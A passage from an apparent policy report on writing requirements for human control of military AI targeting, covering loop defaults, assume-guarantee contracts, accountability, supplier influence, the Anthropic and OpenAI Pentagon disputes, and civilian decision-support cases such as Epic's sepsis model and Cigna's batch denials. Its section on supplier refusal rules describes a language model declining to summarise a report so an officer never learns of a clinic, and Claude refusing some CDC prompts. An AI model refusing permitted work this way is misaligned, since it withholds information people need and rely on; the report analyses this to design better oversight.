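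The best compromise is to base the drone's default action on what a person had already decided when the link failed. If an operator had selected a particular tank, the drone may continue to that tank. If the drone was only searching, it should return, land or destroy itself somewhere harmless. If it loses sight of the selected tank and finds another, it should treat the second as unselected, even if the two look identical. A supplier can test all three cases with a jammer and a few old vehicles.

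Besides stopping or proceeding, a system can pass a request to someone else, as in the clause above. A ship's defence system that loses its supervisor can continue under narrower bounds, firing only at objects on a collision course. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. This definition suggests including a cut-off switch that does not depend on the same cable as the display.

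The next table sets defaults for every loop in the planning cell, with the ship for contrast.

| Loop | If nobody answers | If the link fails | Goes up a level when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapon guidance | The weapon continues to the approved aim point | The same, unless it loses track of its own position; then it aborts | The observer cannot tell where it is heading |
| 2. Engagement approval | No strike | No strike | Expected harm exceeds the limit, or staff disagree about the target |
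| 3. Planning | The software goes on ranking, but sends nothing forward | The screen shows the age of its data and blocks new nominations after an hour | A sample turns up a good option that the ranking hid |
| 4. Target database | The entry lapses after 90 days | Users work from the last copy, and entries still lapse on time | An analyst can find no recent evidence either way |
| 5. Rules, thresholds and model versions | A looser rule does not take effect; a tighter one does | Inner loops keep the last rules they received until those expire | Recent changes together let through a quarter more entries |
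| Ship's missile defence | The system fires within its bounds | It fires within narrower bounds | An object fits the bounds only partly |

Loop 5 deliberately makes it easier to restrict the system than to loosen its limits. An engineer who finds a fault in the ranking software should be able to suspend it at once and debate the decision afterwards, while lowering a threshold can wait for a signature. The same principle would let any analyst suspend a database entry without approval but require a second person to restore it.

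### Rules between the loops

Clauses that are individually sound can still conflict. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system but lose control of the combination, because interacting systems behave unexpectedly. They list this as a problem that needs more research. Two fairly simple rules address part of this problem.

The actions an inner loop permits must be a subset of those the outer loop permits. If the commander permits strikes in a district until 18:00, planners may shorten that to 16:00 but may not extend it to 20:00. Software can check this rule whenever someone changes a setting, and should refuse any change that breaks it. A written instruction is weaker protection. According to Tan, only doctrine and policy restrict some weapons capable of full autonomy to semi-autonomous use, so a change of orders, or one operator who ignores them, would be enough to widen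 their role.

Limits on totals need more care, because the inner limits have to add up to no more than the outer one. Suppose the commander allows five strikes a day in the district and two planning cells work there. If each cell copies the limit into its own settings, both could obey it and the district could still get ten strikes a day. To keep the total at five, one cell might get three strikes and the other two.

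The other rule is that a change in an outer loop must reach the inner loops within a stated time. Suppose the commander puts a building off limits because a clinic has opened there. The database takes up to 15 minutes to update, the planning software refreshes every 10 minutes, and crews hear of the change within another 5. The longest normal delay is therefore 30 minutes, and the writer can put that figure in the contract and test it.

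But an officer may have approved a strike on the building at 09:55. Under the twelve-hour approval from the mapping example, a crew that missed the message could still attack as late as 21:55. The one-hour expiry in the clause moves that limit to 10:55. If 55 minutes is still too long, the crew can confirm the approval just before releasing the weapon, and turn back if nobody replies. Both protections work even if no message gets through, but under the second, jamming would also stop lawful strikes.

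### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who join separately built parts often write an *assume–guarantee contract* for each. It states what the part assumes about everything around it, and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. A power supply might guarantee between 11 and 13 volts, and a radio might assume between 10 and 14. The two fit, because any voltage that keeps the first promise also satisfies the second. In general, one part can rely on another if the supplier's guarantee implies the user's assumption:

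guarantee of the supplying part ⇒ assumption of the using part

Decision loops can have such contracts too. Suppose two teams separately write the requirements for the planning cell, before anyone has proposed the 90-day limit.

| Loop | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Target development | Reports arrive when a building changes use | An analyst has checked every entry within the past 365 days |
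| 2. Engagement approval | An analyst has checked the entry within the past 30 days | No strike goes ahead without an officer's judgement on current evidence |

A 365-day-old record meets loop 4's guarantee but violates loop 2's assumption. Comparing the two lines reveals this conflict before the cell plans any strikes. Each team's document looks reasonable alone, so an inspector could pass both. No analyst had looked at the warehouse entry for eight months, yet it still met the yearly guarantee. Accounts of the strike on the school in Minab also describe a stale target record.

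The table contains a second fault. Loop 4 assumes that somebody reports when a building changes use, but no loop guarantees it. The same gap appears in the STPA map as missing feedback and in the contracts as an assumption without a matching guarantee. A clerk could find it by comparing the assumptions and guarantees in a spreadsheet.

One way to fix the 30-day mismatch is for analysts to recheck all 400 entries every 30 days. At 45 minutes each, the roughly 13 entries a day would take ten hours. The officer could instead accept records up to 90 days old, which would reduce the work to three hours and twenty minutes a day but give up most of the freshness the officer asked for.

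A repair that takes less time than the monthly check is to keep the 90-day cycle for the whole database and, when a planner nominates an entry, recheck it if its last check is more than 30 days old. If checks are spread evenly over the cycle, about two in three nominations would need a recheck. With three nominations in each of two daily shifts, that adds four checks, or three hours of work, a day. The daily total is six hours and twenty minutes instead of ten hours, and the extra checks cover the buildings that the force is about to hit. Loop 2 still assumes that an entry was checked within the past 30 days, and the recheck now guarantees this.

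Both teams also have to mean the same thing by "checked". An analyst could open the file, find nothing new and press "confirm". Or the analyst could study a satellite image that was already 20 days old. An officer who approves the strike 30 days later would then be relying on a 50-day-old view of the building. The contract should therefore limit the age of the evidence as well as the time since someone last looked at it.

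Guarantees about people and AI are seldom absolute. If the guarantee for loop 4 is that analysts check 95% of entries on time, 20 of the 400 may be out of date, and the officer cannot tell which. A more useful guarantee is that every entry is either up to date or marked as overdue. Because software applies the mark, this guarantee can hold even when analysts fall behind, and the officer knows which entries to doubt.

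Contracts also help when a supplier replaces a component. As far as the contract goes, a new version is safe to swap in if it guarantees at least as much as the old one and assumes no more. Suppose a new ranking model is more accurate but needs images less than seven days old, where the old model accepted images up to 30 days old. The new model fails the second condition because it assumes more. After a week of cloud, it could perform worse than the old one, even if it did better in every test on fresh images. Somebody has to confirm that the cell can supply recent enough images before anyone installs the new model.

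A contract cannot protect against an assumption that nobody wrote down. Both teams in the example probably assumed that a building has only one use at a time, and neither would have thought to mention this before a family moved into the back of an ammunition store.

### Terms that resist exact wording

No number can replace the word "excessive" in the law's proportionality rule. The clause above uses a figure of five deaths only to decide who judges the attack. Four deaths may well be excessive for a nearly empty store, so the officer still has to weigh them. Staff may forget this and treat any attack below the figure as permitted. They may also learn to keep their estimates below it, so someone should check the log for estimates that cluster at five.

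"Appropriate" is harder still to specify, because it covers the whole arrangement. Congress may soon put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate text does not say what this judgment would look like. The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (quoted by Liang), which raises the same question. Calvert's (2025) *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* similarly argues that "meaningful human control" gives designers too little to work from.

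A contract can state that, for this planning cell, appropriate judgement includes at least the eight requirements in the table, without defining the term for every weapon. This is better than only citing Directive 3000.09, which may change during the contract. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June to ask what would offset the risks if a hurried revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. Such a revision could reduce the obligations of a supplier whose contract only cites the directive, without any renegotiation.

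Examples can make some vague terms precise enough. The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and explains that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group but a model of tank does not. The contract could clarify "attack" in the same way, by stating that forty drones sent against one column within ten minutes make up one attack, and that forty drones sent to search a town do not.

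Control can also be scored. Calvert describes a method from automated driving that scores how far each person connected with a vehicle, from driver to designer, can exert meaningful control. Such a score can help compare two designs, but someone has to choose the factors and their weights, and suppliers will design their systems to score well on them.

Requirements should not demand certainty. CSET lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no software can fully remove. If a contract requires a "confirmed" forecast, the supplier will label the forecast "confirmed" even though it is still uncertain. The contract can instead require the supplier to report the evidence behind the forecast, the date of that evidence, and what the software could not establish.

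For "excessive", the writer can require the officer to record, in a sentence or two, what advantage the strike offers and why the expected harm is acceptable. A tester can then check that the record exists, and a lawyer can dispute its reasoning. Reviewers can also see in the log whether the officer pasted the same text for every strike.

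## Assigning responsibility across commanders, operators and suppliers

The requirements for the planning cell specify what must happen before a strike, but not who is responsible if a weapon still hits an empty warehouse. Several parties could reasonably blame someone else: the approving officer could blame the analysts, who never rechecked the entry; the analysts could blame the commander, who gave them no deadline; and the commander could blame the company whose approval screen left out the date of the last check.

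### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Responsibility* for a task means having to do it. *Accountability* means having to explain the result to someone entitled to ask. *Legal liability* means that a court can punish a person or organisation, or make them pay compensation. After the warehouse strike, these could fall on three different parties. An analyst had the task of rechecking entries, the chief analyst has to explain why nobody rechecked them for eight months, and the state may owe compensation for failing to take feasible precautions, even if no individual committed a crime.

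Writers on military AI often use "responsible" to cover both making a decision and accounting for it. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) do this in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, where they also observe that "responsible AI" has no agreed definition. A contract should separate the two meanings, because several people can share a task, but if several are accountable for it, each may leave the explaining to the others.

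A specification can affect whom a court holds liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded makers of military equipment from certain lawsuits over faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers that only the maker knew about. A supplier that builds an approval screen exactly as specified may therefore escape liability for the missing date, but the warning condition gives a supplier that notices the omission a reason to report it.

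### What a commander must know and be able to prevent

Commanders answer for their own orders. *Command responsibility* also makes them criminally liable for some crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable only if they had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution. Additional Protocol I has a slightly different test from "should have known": whether superiors had information that should have led them to that conclusion. The United States has ratified neither treaty, although in 1946 its Supreme Court let stand the death sentence of a Japanese general, Tomoyuki Yamashita, for failing to control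 his troops.

This doctrine rarely covers mistakes by AI. Software cannot commit a crime, and a mistaken strike is usually not a crime, because most war crimes require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. The officer honestly believed that the warehouse was an ammunition store, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The result would be different if the log showed an officer knowingly approving strikes on family homes for weeks while the commander left that officer in post.

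The log has some legal weight under the knowledge test, because a commander who receives a weekly count of approvals based on old evidence can hardly claim ignorance later. Some commanders might prefer not to receive the count, so the specification should list the figures they receive and require them to acknowledge each report.

Commanders also need the practical power to prevent harm. If only the supplier's engineer can suspend the ranking software, a commander who learns that it is nominating clinics as targets may have no quick remedy except to stop all strikes.

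### When nobody seems to be responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning blame. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine's behaviour if that party could predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that nobody wrote or can foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed.

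The warehouse case mostly does not fit this description. People decided how often to recheck entries and what to show on the screen, and the result was predictable. The problem was that one task had not been assigned to anyone. A ranking model that has learned from past strikes to raise the score of any building with lorries outside at night, and so nominates a bakery, would fit better because the programmers never wrote that rule and the planners cannot see it.

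The usual reply is that people can assign responsibility earlier, when someone decides to use the model. Suppose tests show that one approved strike in 200 will hit a harmless building because everyone relied on a wrong model output. At six strikes a day, the commander should expect this about every 33 days. The commander cannot predict which building will be hit, but knows to expect such errors and can reject the model or narrow its bounds. This is a good argument for making the commander accountable but a weaker one for punishment, because criminal blame normally depends on what someone knew or intended about a particular act. The argument also depends on somebody having measured the error rate under conditions like the present ones.

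*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns a similar idea into a design condition. Its *tracing condition* requires at least one person who designs or uses a system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the warehouse case, nobody met both requirements. The officer expected to answer for the strike but did not know how old the evidence was, while an engineer at the supplier knew that the screen showed no dates but never expected to answer for a strike.

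Blame for a failure tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator in a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

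The approving officer is in the same position. To check for a crumple zone, an inquiry can list what each person it might blame could see and change. In the original cell, the officer saw an undated description and had four minutes to decide, a limit set by someone else. Under the revised requirements, which add the date and more time, an inquiry could fairly ask why the officer approved a strike based on an old record.

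### Naming people in advance

IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) covers who is responsible for a military system from its earliest stages onward. According to Assaad and Hepworth, it has nine stages and five activities to repeat at each, which makes 45 entries to complete. They cut it to four stages (plan, design, develop, deploy) and three activities: checking the legal and policy requirements, preparing the people, and assessing the risks. The shorter version has 12 entries but puts everything after delivery into one stage. In the planning cell, that stage would contain all five loops and the eight months in which nobody looked at the warehouse entry. A life-cycle framework works best for decisions made before a system enters service, such as who accepts it from the supplier.

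British policy gives that person a reason to refuse. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a training card made with Dstl, rules out any deployment without clear lines of accountability. It says that the designated duty holder, who formally takes on the risk, should not accept those lines unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risk. An officer offered four minutes and an undated entry could therefore refuse. The card also extends responsibility to outside companies that build or integrate the system.

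The defence ministry's binding policy is JSP 936 (2024), a directive on dependable AI. The roles it names include a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation, who oversees how that organisation applies the policy. A worried engineer can approach this officer, but one person overseeing a whole service will not know that a screen in one cell lacks a date. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, note that a critic called the directive "a doctrine of process, not prohibition", though they regard it as a promising early step.

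Müller and colleagues focus on *integrators*, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Research and policy mostly concentrate on developers and users, yet integrators tell developers what users need and teach users what the output means. Müller and colleagues give the example of Japanese operators in the Second World War, who reused codewords and so helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. They think better integration, including training for the operators, might have prevented this.

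In the planning cell, an integrator probably decided which database fields would appear on the approval screen. That decision hid the age of the evidence from every officer who used the screen, though nobody would have called it a targeting decision. An integrator may also be best placed to meet the tracing condition, by understanding both the software and its use.

Müller and colleagues warn that senior users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, so integrators may keep quiet about a problem. They are writing about decisions to go to war, where users may be ministers or generals, and they rely on historical examples and have no measurements. The warning also applies to a targeting cell, which should therefore have a named *integration lead* with written authority to suspend software. The lead should report to someone other than the planners who want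 to use the software.

### How a supplier can change an inner loop

Suppose the ranking software scores entries from 0 to 100, and the commander has set the threshold at 70. The supplier then delivers a new version that gives slightly higher scores, so 85 entries pass instead of 60. The threshold is still 70, but the commander chose it for the previous version. Approval of a threshold should therefore lapse whenever the version changes, so that somebody has to choose the number again. The same applies to the supplier's default thresholds, which perhaps nobody in the cell ever chose.

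A refusal rule can do more harm because it may leave no trace. Suppose a language model summarises the reports on each building, and its maker has trained it to decline graphic descriptions of injuries. A new report describes doctors treating wounded children beside an ammunition store. The model declines to summarise it, so the officer sees an empty field and doesn't learn of the clinic, which is a reason not to attack. Whenever the model refuses, the software should show the refusal and send the original report to a person.

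In 2025, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one made for government, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. A buyer therefore has to test the exact version it will use, because versions with the same brand name may refuse different prompts.

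*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes other ways suppliers gain influence, none of which requires bad intent. A supplier can withdraw its service or threaten to, which gives it a strong bargaining position once a headquarters has built its work around one model. It may hold the only records that explain an output. Staff may also gradually adjust their expectations to whatever the main model does well.

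### What decision sovereignty would require

Wei and Shu define *decision sovereignty* as a state's ability to keep authority over six parts of an AI-supported decision, even when companies supply the models. The table applies each part to the planning cell.

| Part | What the state controls | In the planning cell |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A ranking may guide planners but may not approve a strike |
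| Routing | Which model or person handles each task | If the ranking model fails, planners use a second model or rank by hand |
| Version | When to install, keep or restore a model | No new version runs until the commander accepts it |
| Constraints | Refusals, limits on use and when to go up a level | The cell sees each refusal and can send the case to a person |
| Audit | Logs and records of where data came from | The cell keeps the logs on its own computers |
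| Action | Final approval | The officer approves each strike |

Wei and Shu would place suppliers' models inside a layer of software that the state owns. The models produce analysis in a standard format, and the state's layer routes it, checks it against the rules, records it and requires a person's approval before any action. If every model uses the same format, the state can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Wei and Shu would have buyers check whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

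The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu withhold the details of the proprietary design behind it, so outsiders cannot judge how well that design works. A more basic limit is that a state-owned layer can block bad recommendations but cannot supply good ones that the model never produced. Sovereignty also does not guarantee oversight, because a state with complete control over the constraints could remove them all, along with the approving officer.

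Keeping an old version also means keeping its known faults. The cell can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions side by side before it switches. If the new version drops nine of the 60 entries above the threshold and adds 14, a person spending ten minutes on each difference could examine all 23 in under four hours.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

Until 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and began removing Claude from its systems.

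The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders they appoint should decide how a country fights because they, unlike a company, answer for military operations. On this view, a supplier should not be able to forbid what the law allows. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in a meeting that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions. In a fast engagement, that would put a supplier's employee inside the approval loop. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which raised doubts about whether the software would keep working.

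Anthropic bases its case on what its product can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The company said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued in court that a government dissatisfied with a model can choose not to buy it.

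On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the law on supply-chain risks. The record showed that the prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new model before approving it for use.

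The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the broader 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch did not decide the case, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

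Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so. The two courts applied different definitions of risk, so their rulings can both stand. Lin described a model already in place that the supplier could not reach, while the appeals judges were concerned with the next version, which the supplier would train. A contract therefore has to cover both the model in use and the next version.

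In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published terms that allow the department to use its system for all lawful purposes, but bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction prohibits little by itself, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says that the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a looser later directive should not weaken the restriction.

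OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and keeps staff with security clearances involved. Cloud-only access would keep a model out of weapons that must work without a connection, but not out of a headquarters. Amodei, who runs a competitor, dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained.

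Anthropic's contract thus had the stricter prohibition but no technical means of enforcing it, while OpenAI's has looser wording but leaves the company in control of more of the running system. By Wei and Shu's measure, OpenAI's arrangement gives the state less control over constraints. Both wordings leave gaps that a specification would have to fill. It would have to define "lethal autonomous warfare" and settle, for instance, whether the term includes a weapon with a supervisor who can veto. If a clause requires human control only where policy requires it, the specification would have to state the policy's actual requirement.

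Neither agreement would have prevented the strike on the warehouse. A person approved it, for a purpose that everyone thought lawful.

### Who must act when something is wrong

The writer can find gaps before an accident by asking who must act in each loop if the data, the model or the bounds turn out to be wrong. Each answer must be a post that one identifiable person holds at any given time. The next table lists one accountable person for each loop in the planning cell, followed by the answers to these questions.

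| Loop | Accountable person | If the data are wrong | If the model is wrong | If the bounds are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapon guidance | Captain of the strike aircraft | The captain aborts | The weapons engineer withdraws weapons with that software | The approving officer cancels the approval |
| 2. Engagement approval | Approving officer on duty | The officer refuses the strike | The integration lead switches off the tool that estimates civilian harm, and staff estimate by hand | The commander narrows the rules |
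| 3. Planning | Chief planner | The chief planner blocks the nomination | The integration lead restores the previous version | The commander changes the weights or limits |
| 4. Target database | Chief analyst | The chief analyst suspends the entry | The integration lead stops the software from matching reports to buildings | The commander shortens the 90-day limit |
| 5. Rules, thresholds and model versions | Commander | The commander orders a recount from the original logs | The commander suspends the version in every loop | The commander's superior changes the orders |

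The accountable person need not do all the work. The chief analyst can assign entries to ten analysts, but still has to explain why nobody rechecked a particular entry. When shifts change, the outgoing officer should record the handover so that it is clear who is accountable for an approval given at 07:55.

Staff in the original cell would have answered the same questions poorly. Asked who must act if an entry is wrong, they would probably have said "the analysts", and each analyst could have expected another to do it. Asked about a fault in the ranking model, they might have said "the supplier", which could mean a help desk that is closed at weekends. There was no limit on the age of an entry, so nobody could have been responsible for one.

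Once every box has a name, the assignments still need testing. A tester can phone each person at three in the morning, describe a fault and ask what they would do. If someone has to ask for permission first, or didn't know the job was theirs, there is another gap to fix. The integration lead appears in three boxes, and covering that post around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. If the cell has only one integration lead, it should give the approving officer authority to switch off the same software at night.

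The supplier is not in the table because nobody in the cell can order a company's engineer to act, so its duties belong in the contract. A supplier may add a disclaimer that the customer makes every decision, as sellers of medical and insurance software do, but the customer cannot act on a fault that only the supplier knows about. If the contract gives the supplier ten working days to report a serious fault, a cell approving six strikes a day could approve 84 in those two weeks. The contract should require the supplier to phone the integration lead within an hour, and let the lead suspend the software without the supplier's consent.

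## What commercial decision-support software shows

Hospitals, insurers and banks have long used software that warns, scores or recommends while a person formally decides, and military suppliers now offer the same arrangement. These civilian products have left better records than most targeting systems. Researchers and courts can often find out how many recommendations the software made, how often people rejected them and how long the checking took, and sometimes how many recommendations were wrong.

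### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Hospitals usually buy the rules that trigger these warnings from a drug-information company and choose which ones to switch on.

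*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the early studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings. This *override rate*, the share of all machine recommendations that reviewers reject, is a poor measure by itself, because a doctor who dismisses a pointless warning has done nothing wrong. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) also assessed whether a sample of the overrides had been appropriate. Doctors overrode 78% of warnings about kidney function and 77% of warnings about allergies, but only 12% of the kidney overrides were appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. Doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney warnings and about six of every 100 allergy warnings. A contract that set a target for the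 override rate would treat the two kinds of warning as equally good.

Adding warnings makes people pay less attention to each one. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. Suppose that figure holds as a constant multiplier. If a lone reminder has a probability *a* of acceptance, then *n* reminders produce this many acceptances on average:

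*n* × *a* × 0.7^(*n* − 1)

For one to four reminders, that gives totals of 1, 1.4, 1.47 and 1.37 times *a*, so the fourth reminder lowers the total. With four reminders, the clinician is also only about a third as likely to accept the most important one as if it had appeared alone. The real curve is surely less regular, and the study observed ordinary practice, where patients who trigger many reminders may differ from those who trigger one. Still, a planner who wants to add a seemingly harmless warning to an approval screen should have to show how it affects responses to the other warnings.

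Software suppliers have a reason to include unnecessary warnings. Kesselheim and colleagues (2011), writing in *Health Affairs*, describe companies' fear that a patient will sue over a warning they left out. An unnecessary warning wastes the hospital's time but costs the company nothing.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many large American hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The hospital picks the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

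*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. With a threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or a third. Clinicians had not treated 183 of those 843 patients in time, so staff would have had to respond to alerts in 38 stays to find one patient they were missing. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the first higher 63% of the time. Epic's information for customers put this figure at 76% to 83%.

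Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and skipped the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Michigan's threshold was within the recommended range, which weakens the reply, but a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department gives it some support (Tarabichi et al., 2022). The alert there went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients whose alerts were visible to staff received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The same product can apparently be poor at finding overlooked patients across a whole hospital but useful for speeding up treatment in one department where a pharmacist is assigned to act.

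Tuning also goes out of date. Another study by Wong's group found that when Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled, although the threshold had not changed.

In 2022 Epic revised the model. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the score depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. The antibiotics change mattered because a model that uses doctors' orders partly repeats what the doctors already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) measured this effect at Michigan. Over the whole hospital stay, Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When the study counted only scores from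 before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%, and when it counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the figure was close to chance.

The planning cell could easily introduce the same circularity. Suppose the ranking software raises a building's score whenever analysts request more images of it. An analyst with a hunch about a bakery orders three images, the score goes up, and the planner takes the high score as independent support for the hunch. The software would seem excellent to anyone who tested only its final scores.

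### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, checks some bills with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test with the code for the patient's illness. If Cigna's list allows the combination, the company pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

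The 300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, the work of about 70 full-time doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to deny them. The savings depended on not reviewing each case, and a rule that required only a doctor's decision let the company comply by having a doctor sign the denials.

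Cigna (2023) accused the media of misrepresenting the process. In a fuller statement, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, is used only after the patient has been treated, and does not use AI. It also says that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, that its medical directors review those where the codes don't match, and that physicians can resubmit claims with corrected codes. If 94% were also paid automatically in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims.

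It is sensible to let the software act alone when it pays, which hurts no patient, and to require a person to act before a denial. The weakness is that Cigna's "review" may not include reading the patient's records. Cigna does not say in its statement that the doctors read them, and Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

Cigna did think carefully about denials, but years earlier, when it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014. According to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained, adding the test would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test. In the planning cell, this would be a loop 5 decision, and a reviewer who inspected only the signatures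 on individual denials would not have seen it.

Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previous deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled for van Terheyden seven months after the test.

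The courts have not yet decided whether the process was lawful. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to certify the class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

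### nH Predict and the date of the next review

The UnitedHealth dispute involves a subtler kind of influence. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for older patients who leave hospital for a nursing facility. The tool nH Predict compares each patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. In a suit filed in November 2023, patients and their families allege that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment.

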